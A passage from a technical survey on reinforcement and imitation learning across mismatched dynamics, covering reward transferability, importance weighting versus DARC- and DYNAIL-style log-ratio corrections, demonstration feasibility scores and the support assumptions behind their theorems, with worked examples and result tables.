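With real data, a recovered reward can fail to transfer even when the worlds pass the rank test. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the expert earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first world, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. These two worlds pass the rank test, but the expert has so little influence over the next state in either of them that its behaviour reveals almost nothing about which state it prefers. The reversed reward, −1 in state 1, explains the demonstrations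 perfectly in the first world and almost perfectly in the second. In a third world, where an agent in state 1 can decide whether to stay there, a policy trained on the reversed reward favours leaving and does badly.

The first of those worlds is also a counterexample to the AIRL paper's broader theorem, which covers both deterministic and random dynamics. It meets the theorem's conditions because the true and reversed rewards both depend only on the state, either state can follow the other, and both rewards lead to the same policy, yet the rewards are opposites. The published proof assumes that if the average value of h is the same for every action, h must be the same in every possible next state. This is correct when each action has one definite outcome, but not when outcomes are random. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*,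 Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note that existing theory for this kind of reward shaping does not apply in random environments. They propose estimating a transition model and including it in the shaping.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle that measures how different the shaping terms of two worlds are. Suppose that both experts are optimal for the learned reward to within some small error ε̂. The guaranteed error in any other world is then proportional to

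ε̂ / sin²(θ/2),

where θ is the second of these angles. (The first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is harmless everywhere.) With an angle of 6 degrees instead of 60, the bound is about 90 times larger. The remaining factors can also be huge, and for ordinary entropy they grow exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1, so the formula is a better guide to choosing worlds than to predicting errors.

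The idea was tested in a gridworld where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind made the two worlds more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a world with a south wind and to one with no wind but rearranged actions. A separate theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to worlds close enough to the expert's. However, the error bound includes a term that depends on how different the new world is, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

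Villin and colleagues split the error similarly for many worlds. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new world but that none of the available worlds reveal, so only adding a suitable world can reduce this part.

Their experiments used randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training worlds, they measured the largest shortfall in performance over 1,000 unseen ones. In the "evenly diverse" sets, all the training worlds differed from each other by similar amounts, while the "mixed" sets contained both similar and very different worlds:

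| Method | Shortfall (× 100), evenly diverse | Shortfall (× 100), mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned; learner chooses the worlds | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learned; worlds taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy from several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one world, the learned reward did slightly worse than a copied policy, even though the learner could optimise for that reward in each new world. Rewards therefore don't automatically transfer better than behaviour. With demonstrations from several worlds, the learned reward did clearly better. The worlds were small enough for exact computation and the results are averages over 20 runs, so they test the theory well but are weaker evidence about robots with neural-network rewards.

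The most useful world for learning a reward may be one where the expert cannot succeed. From a set of 100 random mazes, the learner often selected ones with unreachable goals for demonstrations. An expert that cannot reach the goal moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good.

### Reusing a corrected reward in a third world

A reward that contains the log-ratio also depends on P_L, so it can become wrong when the learner's dynamics change. Suppose f(s,a,s') includes log P_D − log P_L for the 0.9/0.3 action, and engineers then repair the robot so that the action again succeeds nine times in ten. The robot's world now matches the demonstrator's, so the correction should be zero. But the old correction, which on average penalized the damaged robot for trying the action, now adds an average bonus of 0.79 each time the repaired robot tries it.

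Storing r and the log-ratio separately avoids this error, since one can estimate a new ratio for each world and add it to the same r, but it doesn't determine which r to store. If r depends on the action and the demonstrations came from a single world, r may already contain γE_{P_D}[h(s')], and the resulting error will differ in every world where someone reuses r.

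## When is the ratio used to reweight data instead of changing the reward?

Adding a logarithm to the reward changes what the policy tries to do. Researchers use the ratio itself when they want to compute an average for the learner's world from data recorded in the demonstrator's. If each recorded outcome counts P_L(s'|s,a)/P_D(s'|s,a) times, the weighted average of any quantity g equals its plain average in the learner's world:

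Σ P_D · (P_L/P_D) · g = Σ P_L · g.

For the 0.9/0.3 action, a success has weight 1/3 and a failure has weight 7. In 100 recorded tries, the 90 successes count as 30 and the 10 failures count as 70, which is what 100 tries in the learner's world would give on average. In reinforcement learning with a known reward, the weight on practice data is P_deployment/P_practice.

Unlike DARC's correction, a weight doesn't penalise a difference in dynamics itself, and its effect doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Very small ratios cause problems for logarithms, while very large ones cause problems for weights. A step that is possible only in the demonstrator's world has a weight of zero, which removes it from the data, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An outcome 1,000 times more likely in the learner's world adds only 6.9 to a reward, but as a weight it makes one sample count as much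 as 1,000 ordinary ones.

### One step or the whole trajectory

A one-step weight corrects the probabilities of what follows an action, but not how often the demonstrator reached the state where it took that action. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in its own world and 0.3 in the learner's, then takes a second action that has the same effect in both. In 100 recordings, 90 of the second steps start from a success and 10 from a failure, but in the learner's world the split would be 30 and 70. One-step weighting doesn't correct this because the second step's ratio is 1. Correcting it requires multiplying each second step's weight by the first step's ratio, which is 1/3 after a success and 7 after a failure.

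In general, the weight for a state and action at time t is the product of the ratios for all earlier steps:

wₜ = Πᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ P_L(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ) / P_D(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ).

The policy's probabilities cancel because the same policy appears in the numerator and the denominator. The weighted data therefore show which states the demonstrator's policy would reach under the learner's dynamics. An expert better adapted to those dynamics might avoid these states. For any other policy, the product must also include the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

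The behavioural cloning loss, −log π(a|s), doesn't depend on the next state, and the one-step weights average to 1 for each state and action. One-step weighting therefore leaves the average loss unchanged and only adds noise. Weighting by the product of the one-step weights can help, because it makes the cloned policy fit the states that the demonstrator's policy would visit in the learner's world.

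To derive the lower bound for DARC, Eysenbach and colleagues first write the deployment average of exp(Σ r) as a practice average weighted by the same product of ratios. Moving the product inside the exponential turns it into a sum of log-ratios, one per step, which DARC can add to the rewards.

### How products lose information

Products of ratios quickly become extreme. Ten successes in a row have weight (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017, and ten failures in a row have weight 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. More than a third of the demonstrator's ten-step runs are all successes, and these get almost no weight. A typical run in the learner's world has seven failures, but only about one in 114,000 of the demonstrator's runs does.

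The weights still average to 1 over infinitely many runs, but usually not over a realistic sample. With 100 runs, there is about an 85% chance that none has five or more failures. Runs with four or fewer failures would make up only about 5% of runs in the learner's world, so the average weight in such a sample is usually far below 1. Occasionally a sample includes a run with many failures, which outweighs all the others.

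The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss. For 100 single tries with the expected 90 successes and 10 failures, it is 100²/500 = 20, so the weighted data give about as much information as 20 tries in the learner's world. Each additional step divides the effective sample size by another factor of five. With ten-step runs, it takes about 9.8 million recorded runs to get an effective sample size of one.

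Much of this variance can be unnecessary. If every attempt starts from the same position, the tenth needs no correction for its starting point, so the right weight for its state and action is 1. The product of the nine earlier ratios also averages 1, but it ranges from 0.00005 to 40 million.

One can avoid the product by directly estimating how often each state and action occurs in one distribution relative to the other. Burnwal and colleagues describe a family of methods, distribution correction estimation (DICE), that use these frequencies to train the policy. The frequencies must satisfy a balance equation, in which how often a state occurs equals how often episodes start there plus how often they reach it from other states. That equation contains the dynamics, so applying it to the learner's world requires transitions from that world. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*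 includes a proof that the weights in one such method, DemoDICE, converge when the number of states is finite.

### Weighting rewards or weighting losses

When the reward is known, an algorithm can apply the ratio in more than one place. Guo and colleagues tested two versions from a 2021 thesis by Joshua Holla. One multiplies each practice transition's reward by the ratio. The other uses the ratio to weight each transition's contribution to the two losses in soft actor-critic, where the critic estimates the total future reward of each action and the actor is the policy.

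These choices have different effects. The critic learns its estimate Q(s,a) by moving it towards a target y, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the weight w multiplies the squared error, the best estimate is

Q(s,a) = E_practice[w·y] / E_practice[w] = E_deployment[y],

which is the correct average for the deployment world. Weighting the reward corrects only the immediate part of the target. The value of the next state is still averaged over the practice world's outcomes.

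Suppose the 0.9/0.3 action earns nothing immediately, a success leads to a state worth 10, a failure leads to a state worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The true value in deployment is 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7. Weighting the critic's loss gives 2.7, but weighting the reward gives 8.1, the same as no correction, because the immediate reward is zero. One-step weights are enough for the critic because it learns a separate value for each state and action and passes corrected values back from later steps. In the actor's loss, exact weights average to 1 for each recorded state and action, so they add noise without correcting anything.

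Guo and colleagues compared the two versions on four simulated robots under five changes of dynamics. In one, the practice robot had a faulty joint and the deployment robot was intact. The other four raised or lowered the deployment world's gravity or density by half. The results for the faulty joint and for stronger gravity, with standard deviations across runs, were:

| Change | Robot | Weighted reward | Weighted losses |
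|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty joint in practice | Half-cheetah | 6,007 ± 863 | 6,934 ± 231 |
| Faulty joint in practice | Ant | 1,463 ± 1,055 | 2,753 ± 94 |
| Faulty joint in practice | Walker | 3,092 ± 434 | 3,881 ± 269 |
| Faulty joint in practice | Reacher arm | −17.6 ± 0.25 | −14.1 ± 0.16 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Half-cheetah | 2,718 ± 1,978 | 3,576 ± 312 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Ant | 1,712 ± 393 | 2,396 ± 573 |
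| Gravity × 1.5 | Walker | 1,543 ± 604 | 1,369 ± 705 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Reacher arm | −14.6 ± 0.8 | −47.4 ± 8.3 |

Across all five changes, weighting the losses had a higher mean than weighting the reward in 18 of 20 comparisons, as the derivation would suggest. But most of the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. Only five exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, and one of those favours weighting the reward (the arm under stronger gravity). The ant's mean of 2,396 also appears under halved density, which may be a copying error.

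In Guo and colleagues' experiments, weighting the losses gave a higher mean return in deployment than DARC in 14 of 20 cases. This differs from the results in the DARC paper, where the importance-weighting baseline did much worse than adding the log-ratio to the reward.

The choice of tasks is probably part of the explanation. Eysenbach and colleagues disabled joints in the deployment robot, which suits DARC, whereas Guo and colleagues mostly tested changes that DARC handles badly. Implementation may matter too. Both papers get the weight by exponentiating an estimated log-ratio, which magnifies errors. If the estimate is too high by 2, the weight is more than seven times too large. Clipping can limit these errors, and Guo and colleagues tuned it to work well for the weighting methods. So neither paper settles whether weights or logarithms are better in general.

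### Clipping and longer products

Clipping replaces any weight outside a chosen interval with the nearest limit. This reduces variance but adds bias. If the largest weight allowed is 5, each failure of the 0.9/0.3 action counts five times instead of seven. The 100 recorded tries then count as 30 successes and 50 failures, so the estimated success rate is 37.5% instead of 30%. The effective sample size rises from 20 to about 25.

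Guo and colleagues clipped one-step weights to between 0.01 and 100 for all the methods that use them. This is equivalent to clipping the log-ratio to between −4.6 and 4.6, close to DYNAIL's limits of −5 and 5. When they tried other intervals on the half-cheetah and walker with the faulty practice joint, the weighted losses performed significantly worse. Returns varied much more during training with weights from 0.001 to 1,000 than with weights from 0.1 to 10. But too narrow an interval removes information about how the worlds differ.

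This sensitivity is a problem because the best interval is hard to find without measuring returns in the deployment world, and the method is meant for cases where rewards there are unavailable. Guo and colleagues' own method, DARAIL, was less sensitive. It applies the weight only to the difference between the true reward and a learned estimate, so an extreme weight does little harm when the estimate is good.

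They also compared one-step weights with products over the last 10 or 50 steps, again on the half-cheetah and walker. They didn't use the product over the whole trajectory because it could produce values the computer can't represent. One-step weights clearly did better for both DARAIL and the weighted reward, and on the half-cheetah the 10-step product did better than the 50-step one. In principle, a weighted sum of rewards needs the product to account for the states a policy would reach in deployment, but in these tests the variance it added evidently hurt performance more than the bias it was meant to remove. The comparison did not include the weighted losses, where one-step weights are already the right correction for the critic.

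In the worked example, clipping the products to between 0.01 and 100 would remove most of the correction. The weight for ten successes would rise by a factor of about 590, while the weight for a typical learner's run, with seven failures, would fall from about 30,500 to 100.

A cruder option is to discard samples with low ratios. In their work on retrieving robot data, Xie and colleagues train only on samples whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold, without further weighting. They acknowledge that this is biased, but prefer it to drawing samples in proportion to their weights, which could have higher variance.

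### Choosing demonstrations the learner can follow

When demonstrations come from several robots, it may be more useful to ask which demonstrations the learner could reproduce at all. The ratio P_L/P_D doesn't measure this, because it compares the results of the same action, while a demonstration is feasible if any action available to the learner produces the same change of state. For example, if the learner's steering is reversed, every demonstrated turn has a ratio of zero, yet the learner can reproduce all of them by steering the other way. If the robots have different sets of actions, the ratio may be undefined.

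Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, measure feasibility by replaying each demonstration. They first let the learner move at random and train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. The model then picks actions to follow the demonstration, and the feasibility score falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance between the demonstration and the replay grows. They multiply this score by a second one, which rates the demonstration's total reward against that of the best feasible demonstration from a similar starting point, so someone must supply each demonstration's total reward.

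In the ant and swimmer tests, 1% of the 1,000 demonstrations were good ones from the learner's own environment. The rest were split evenly between poor demonstrations from that environment and good ones from a robot with different dynamics. The combined score led to better policies than either score alone.

A drawback is that small errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulate during a replay, so a feasible demonstration can look infeasible. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, therefore train a policy by reinforcement learning to stay as close to the demonstrations as it can. Each demonstration's score is

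exp((−Σₜ γᵗ · distanceₜ − C)/σ),

where the distance is between the policy's state and the demonstrated state at the same time. The constant C is usually set so that the most feasible demonstration scores 1, and σ controls how quickly the score falls.

In the longer-wall maze, the learner can follow the demonstrated route most closely by walking right to column four and then back left on its own side of the wall, staying one cell away from the demonstrator for the last four steps. With γ = 1 and σ = 2, that demonstration scores exp(−2), or about 0.14, if another one in the set takes the detour and scores 1, so training would rely mostly on the detour. But if every demonstration takes the blocked route, C shifts and they all score 1, even though the learner still can't follow any of them exactly, because the score only ranks demonstrations against each other.

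Cao, Hao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. Each had four demonstrators, and most of the recordings came from dissimilar robots. Their method had the highest average return on all four, over five runs, but its lead over Cao and Sadigh's feasibility score was not statistically significant on the swimmer (p = 0.116) or the half-cheetah (p = 0.188). *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, which follows the demonstrated states closely, did worse than GAIL, probably because it also followed the infeasible ones. On a real arm restricted to three joints, with 5 demonstrations from that arm and 43 from the full seven-joint version, their method had a clearly higher success rate than the alternatives.

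*Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) takes the score from a discriminator instead. The method first groups similar demonstrations, because one policy cannot follow several conflicting ways of doing a task. Within each group, it trains a policy with GAIL on pairs of successive states, and scores each demonstrated pair by the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the learner. With an ideal discriminator, a pair that the learner produces as often as the demonstrators scores 0.5, one that it produces half as often scores 1/3, and one that it never produces scores 0. The score is therefore a function of a likelihood ratio, but that ratio reflects the policy as well as the dynamics, so a feasible step gets a low score if the trained policy avoids it.

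Qiu and colleagues' method had the highest return on three simulated robots, a driving task and a simulated arm. On the three robots, both earlier feasibility scores did worse than plain GAIL trained on all the demonstrations, so using a poor score can be worse than using no score. However, Cao, Hao and colleagues had trained a separate following policy for each demonstrator, which requires knowing who made each recording. Qiu and colleagues assume this is unknown, and attribute the earlier method's failure to using one policy for a mixed set. In the driving task, removing the grouping step from their method lowered performance, and removing the scores as well lowered it further. Their method needs a new policy and discriminator for each group, so hundreds of groups could require too much computation.

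All three feasibility methods use the score to decide how often training draws each demonstrated step, instead of multiplying the loss by it. Cao and Sadigh want to avoid the numerical problems that very large weights cause, and Cao, Hao and colleagues want to avoid wasting batches in which every weight is close to zero. Drawing by score doesn't create new information. In the 0.9/0.3 example, 70% of the training samples would come from the same ten recorded failures.

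The methods differ in what their weights measure:

| Work | Weight or score | Is it a likelihood ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues; Eysenbach and colleagues' baseline | P_deployment/P_practice | Yes, between two worlds' dynamics |
| Xie and colleagues | Density of state-action pairs in the new task's data relative to the archive | Yes, but not between dynamics |
| Cao and Sadigh | Distance after a replay, times a score for total reward | No |
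| Cao, Hao and colleagues | Distance from the closest path a trained policy can follow | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Discriminator's output for pairs of successive states | A function of one, which mixes policy and dynamics |

Recent work still weights demonstrations by many different scores. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) weights a robot's recorded commands by how they relate in time to the movements that followed. It lists other methods that weight data by a discriminator's output, corrected state-action frequencies, the mutual information between states and actions, or a demonstration's estimated influence on the policy's return. Some methods give more weight to moments when a human intervened. None of these scores directly compares the outcomes of the same action under two different dynamics. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under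 Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses changed dynamics, but it too scores feasibility.

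## What must the two worlds and the data have in common?

A likelihood ratio compares what the same action does in two worlds, so it helps only where that comparison is possible. Similar dynamics alone do not guarantee a benefit. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, data from a similar practice world do not reduce the deployment experience a learner needs unless the learner has further information, such as how far the dynamics have shifted.

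Methods based on the ratio need three conditions to hold: the right transitions must be possible in both worlds, the two datasets must contain the same states and actions, and a policy that is good in the deployment world must also do well in the practice world. These conditions are easy to confuse, but each can fail while the other two hold.

### Which transitions must be possible

For DARC, the support condition is that anything possible in deployment is also possible in practice:

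P_deployment(s'|s,a) > 0 ⟹ P_practice(s'|s,a) > 0, for every s, a and s'.

Every step that is possible in deployment must also be possible in the practice world. Otherwise, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the best deployment policy may depend on behaviour that the agent cannot practise. The practice world can allow steps that are impossible in deployment, because the correction teaches the policy to avoid them.

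Suppose a door below the start leads straight to the goal in deployment. In training the door is jammed, and the only route takes seven steps. An agent that pushes it stays where it is. That never happens in deployment, so DARC penalises the attempt and teaches the seven-step route. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves a related result for policies that must withstand the worst of a range of dynamics. In its example, the agent always stays in a good state during training, but the worst-case dynamics can send it to a bad one. The agent never learns what to do there, and no algorithm can avoid the resulting loss.

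DYNAIL's condition is that anything possible in the learner's world is also possible in the demonstrator's:

P_L(s'|s,a) > 0 ⟹ P_D(s'|s,a) > 0.

The DARC and DYNAIL papers both require, in their own labels, that anything possible in the target also be possible in the source, and Liu and colleagues cite the DARC paper as a precedent. But the labels have opposite roles in the two papers, so the conditions serve different purposes. DARC's condition ensures that the policy can practise whatever it might need. DYNAIL's keeps log P_D − log P_L from being minus infinity on the learner's own samples. ODIRL applies the correction to demonstrations, so it needs the reverse of DYNAIL's condition.

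| Method | Samples that receive the correction | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARC | Practice | Possible in deployment ⟹ possible in practice | The policy can practise useful transitions |
| DYNAIL | Learner's world | Possible under P_L ⟹ possible under P_D | The correction is finite |
| ODIRL | Demonstrations | Possible under P_D ⟹ possible under P_L | The correction is finite |

Importance weighting of practice data requires coverage in the same direction as DARC, because no weight can restore an outcome that never occurs in the data. In the earlier imitation example, only the learner can use the door, which violates DYNAIL's condition. The learner can practise the useful step, but the correction discourages it.

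### Data from the same states and actions

Even if both worlds allow the same transitions, the classifiers can compare the worlds only at states and actions that appear in the data from both.

Suppose the learner tries an action 50 times and succeeds 15 times, but the demonstrations never include that action in that state. Every sample there comes from the learner's world, so both ideal classifiers assign probability 1 to that world. Both logits are infinite, and their difference is undefined. The data would be the same whether the action succeeds in the demonstrator's world with probability 0.9 or 0.1, although log P_D − log P_L for a success is about 1.10 in the first case and −1.10 in the second.

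In the longer-wall maze, DYNAIL's support condition and data overlap can each hold without the other. The support condition holds at column five, but the data do not overlap there because the expert never went there. The data do overlap at the blocked step in column four, where the support condition fails.

Collecting more data with the same policies reduces the estimation error that comes from having few samples, but it does not reduce missing overlap. DARC reduces missing overlap by running one policy in both worlds, whereas in DYNAIL overlap depends on how close the learner stays to the expert's path.

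Some methods for recorded data try to create overlap. Xia and colleagues build their groups around next states in the deployment data and discard practice transitions that fall far from all of them. Every group then contains deployment data, but similar next states do not guarantee similar starting states or actions. In *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) take states and actions from the deployment data and use a learned model of the other world to generate the next states. The two sets then contain the same states and actions, but the model must be accurate at those pairs and may have had little data near them.

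### A good deployment policy must also work in practice

Support and overlap make it possible to estimate the ratio, but they do not ensure that the corrected reward leads to a good policy. In the earlier comparison of three actions, the action that did best in deployment came last in DARC's ranking, even though both of that action's outcomes are possible in both worlds and the agent can try it freely in each. Choosing instead the action that succeeds half the time loses 0.4 per attempt in deployment.

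Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the best deployment policy, π*, earns a similar expected reward in both worlds. If several policies tie for best, only one has to meet this condition. The best practice policy may do badly in deployment, since that is the problem DARC is meant to solve.

### DARC's theorem

The guarantee depends on a set of policies that Eysenbach and colleagues call "no exploit". It contains every policy whose total divergence over a practice trajectory is at most ε:

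E Σₜ KL(P_practice(·|sₜ,aₜ) ‖ P_deployment(·|sₜ,aₜ)) ≤ ε.

DARC in effect maximises reward plus entropy among these policies, for some value of ε. The user does not choose ε directly. If the limit is binding, ε is the total divergence of the policy DARC learns, and this divergence depends on the scale of the reward.

Let J be a policy's expected reward plus entropy, and let R_max be the largest such total for any trajectory. The assumption is that π*'s expected reward differs between the two worlds by at most 2R_max√(ε/2). The theorem then states that

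J_deployment(π_DARC) ≥ J_deployment(π*) − 4R_max√(ε/2).

Its proof has to relate divergence to reward. When one policy runs in both worlds, its two trajectory distributions differ only through the dynamics, so the KL divergence between them is the sum in the definition above. By Pinsker's inequality, the total absolute difference between two distributions is at most 2√(KL/2). Multiplying by R_max shows that, for any no-exploit policy, J differs between the worlds by at most 2R_max√(ε/2).

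The loss in deployment, J_deployment(π*) − J_deployment(π_DARC), then splits into three parts:

| Part of the loss | Upper limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| J_deployment(π*) − J_practice(π*) | 2R_max√(ε/2) | The assumption about π* |
| J_practice(π*) − J_practice(π_DARC) | 0 | DARC's policy is the best no-exploit policy in practice |
| J_practice(π_DARC) − J_deployment(π_DARC) | 2R_max√(ε/2) | DARC's policy is in the no-exploit set |

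The practice values cancel when the three parts are added, which leaves the total of 4R_max√(ε/2).

This guarantee is weak unless the divergence is tiny. If returns lie between 0 and R_max, the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/8. Over a 1,000-step episode, such as the half-cheetah's, the divergence must therefore average less than 0.000125 per step. A single attempt at the action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in practice and 0.3 in deployment has a divergence of 0.79, more than six times the limit for the whole episode.

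### A gap in the proof

The limit of zero in the middle row holds only if π* is in the no-exploit set. The published proof relies on the assumption about rewards to guarantee this, but similar rewards do not imply a small divergence. The argument above shows only that a small divergence implies similar rewards.

For example, suppose an episode lasts one step and the agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, then leads to a left-hand room in practice and a right-hand room in deployment. In each world, it leads to the other room once in 100 million attempts. The second gives a reward of 0.5 and has the same effect in both worlds. The first action is better in both worlds and gives the same reward in each, so π* meets the assumption. But its divergence is about 18.4, and DARC almost always chooses the second action. The resulting ε is about 0.0000003. Even with a generous value of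 R_max that allows for entropy, the theorem's limit on the loss is about 0.03, while DARC's policy loses 0.5 in reward alone.

Assuming directly that π* is in the no-exploit set repairs the proof, but this condition is stronger than the one Eysenbach and colleagues call "lightweight". It requires the best deployment policy to earn a similar reward in practice and to avoid even those differences in dynamics that have no effect on reward.

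The proof does not use DARC's support condition. A finite divergence requires the reverse, that the transitions the policy makes in the practice world are also possible in deployment. This helps explain why DARC worked on the half-cheetah task with a wall, even though that task violates the support condition. The violation occurs only at the wall, so a robot that runs forwards can have a divergence of zero.

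Later work has changed parts of the guarantee. Xia and colleagues keep the assumption about π* but replace √(ε/2) with √(1−e^(−d)), where d is an upper limit on the divergence between the two dynamics. This expression never exceeds 1, but for large d the bound is still too loose to be useful. Guo and colleagues instead assume a limit on how much the dynamics change.

### DYNAIL's theorem concerns the demonstrator's world

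Liu and colleagues use a similar set of policies, but limit the average divergence per step instead of the total over a trajectory. The average is over the states and actions that a policy meets in the learner's world:

E[KL(P_L(·|s,a) ‖ P_D(·|s,a))] ≤ ε.

Let π* now be the best policy in the learner's world, and let ε be the smallest limit that admits it. Let π̂ be the policy that DYNAIL learns, and let ρ^D_π be the state-action distribution that a policy π would produce in the demonstrator's world. With an ideal discriminator, the theorem states that

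KL(ρ^D_π̂ ‖ ρ_E) ≤ KL(ρ^D_π* ‖ ρ_E) + O(γ/(1−γ)·√ε).

The O(·) omits a constant factor. The proof starts in the learner's world, where π̂ resembles the expert at least as closely as any other policy in the set, including π*. It then moves both policies to the demonstrator's world. Each move changes the state distribution by an amount proportional to γ/(1−γ)·√ε, because a difference in one step can affect all later steps. Clipping the discriminator's logits bounds the effect of this change on the KL divergence.

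The theorem therefore limits how much π̂ would differ from the expert in the demonstrator's world, but not how much reward it loses in the learner's world, where it has to act. In the longer-wall maze, a policy that copies the expert's choices perfectly has a divergence of zero in the demonstrator's world, so it satisfies the inequality whatever the right-hand side is. Yet in the learner's world it pushes against the wall forever. The inequality doesn't rule out this failure, which DYNAIL is meant to prevent, although the limit on the set of policies does.

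Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "restricted to the source domain", meaning the demonstrator's world. They say the analysis could extend to the learner's world if a reward were available. Without one, they use resemblance to the expert as a substitute for return.

The additive error can also be large. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so γ/(1−γ) is 99. Even with ε = 0.01, the error is 9.9 times the hidden constant. By comparison, the estimated divergence cannot exceed 20, because the discriminator's logit is clipped at 20.

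The theorem also applies only if the weight η on the correction is small enough for the set to include π*. The user cannot check this because they do not know π*. If the best policy uses a door that never opens for the demonstrator, its divergence is infinite, so the set excludes it for every finite ε.

### Deterministic simulators

In a deterministic world, each action from a given state has exactly one result. If the two worlds give the same result, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If the results differ at all, each is impossible in the other world and the logarithm is infinite. The true ratio therefore cannot distinguish a slight change in friction from a missing leg.

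If both worlds are deterministic, each action has only one possible result in each, so both support conditions hold only if the two worlds are identical. This affects most of the experiments, which use the MuJoCo physics simulator. Liu and colleagues admit in their appendix that their assumption may fail in deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, so they emphasise practical measures such as clipping the discriminator's logits. Eysenbach and colleagues call the need for "sufficiently stochastic" practice dynamics their method's main limitation, and suggest adding noise to the dynamics or combining several practice worlds.

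In the tests on robots with broken joints, only a command of exactly zero to the broken joint has the same effect in both worlds, and a policy that samples commands from a continuous range almost never gives that command. Unless the simulator has other noise, the true divergence of such a policy is infinite, so DARC's theorem gives no guarantee about its performance in these tests.

The classifiers still give finite corrections because their inputs contain noise. Suppose the next states in the two worlds differ by a distance d, and training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the next state. An ideal classifier then compares two overlapping bell curves instead of two points, and the correction for a practice transition is

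−d²/(2σ²).

For a difference of 0.1, the choice of noise changes the correction by a factor of 10,000:

| Noise (σ) | Correction | After clipping at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −50 | −5 |

Noise on the state and action hides small differences further. The resulting penalty is reasonable because it grows with the distance between the outcomes, but its size depends on σ and the clip as well as on the two worlds. DARC's σ of 1 may be why the average correction for the arm with the broken joint could return to zero during training. The policy could still use the joint, as long as the effects were small enough for the noise to hide.

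Adding noise to the dynamics gives the same formula when the noise has the same size in both worlds. The ratio then describes real probabilities, but the policy has to train in a noisier world. Kong and colleagues avoid the infinities by measuring the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If each world has one certain outcome and the two outcomes are 0.1 apart, the distance is 0.1. They use this distance to choose which data to keep and where to explore. DARC's derivation gives no reason to add it to the reward, because it is not a log-ratio.

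### Changing the practice data first

One response to missing support is to alter the practice data before correcting the reward. *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) calls support deficient when at least one transition is possible in deployment but not in practice. It proposes DADS, a method for a learner that can act freely in practice and occasionally in deployment.

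Their analysis bounds the difference in a policy's return between the two worlds using two terms. The first measures how the probabilities differ for outcomes that both worlds allow. The second covers outcomes that only deployment allows, weighting each by its probability and the value of the state it leads to. As printed, the bound omits outcomes that only practice allows. If an action always leads to a state worth 10 in practice and to a different, worthless state in deployment, both terms are zero even though the returns differ. The analysis still helps explain the method, which tries to reduce both terms.

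DADS repeats three operations during training:

1. **Skewing.** It draws each practice transition with a probability proportional to (P_deployment/P_practice)^(1/(1+μ)). Two classifiers estimate the ratio, as in DARC, and μ controls how closely the sample stays to the original practice data.
2. **Blending.** It pairs these transitions with deployment transitions and takes a weighted average of each pair's states, actions, rewards and next states. This technique, called MixUp, comes from supervised learning.
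3. **Correcting the reward.** A second pair of classifiers compares the altered practice data with the deployment data. DADS adds the resulting log-ratio to the reward and trains a policy with soft actor-critic.

With μ = 1, the value used in the experiments, skewing uses the square root of the ratio. For an action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in practice and 0.3 in deployment, successes get a weight of 0.58 and failures get 2.65. The success rate in the sample falls from 90% to about 66%. With μ = 0, it would fall to the deployment rate of 30%, as it does with the full ratio.

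Skewing cannot supply an outcome that is missing from the practice data, so DADS also blends practice transitions with deployment transitions. It averages whole transitions because, with continuous states, the two datasets almost never contain the same state and action. The weights are random, and about two thirds of the blends take at least 90% from one of their two transitions. Some blends may still be physically impossible, such as a position halfway through a wall. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use skewing to remove unlikely practice transitions before blending. The blends also include deployment rewards, which DARC does not need.

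They tested DADS on a simulated ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker. To create gaps in support, they added different random noise to the positions and velocities in each world. For the walker, the practice noise was spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, while the deployment noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004:

| Overlap | Centre of deployment noise in each position | Share of that noise inside the practice range |
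|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.015 | 89% |
| Medium | 0.020 | 50% |
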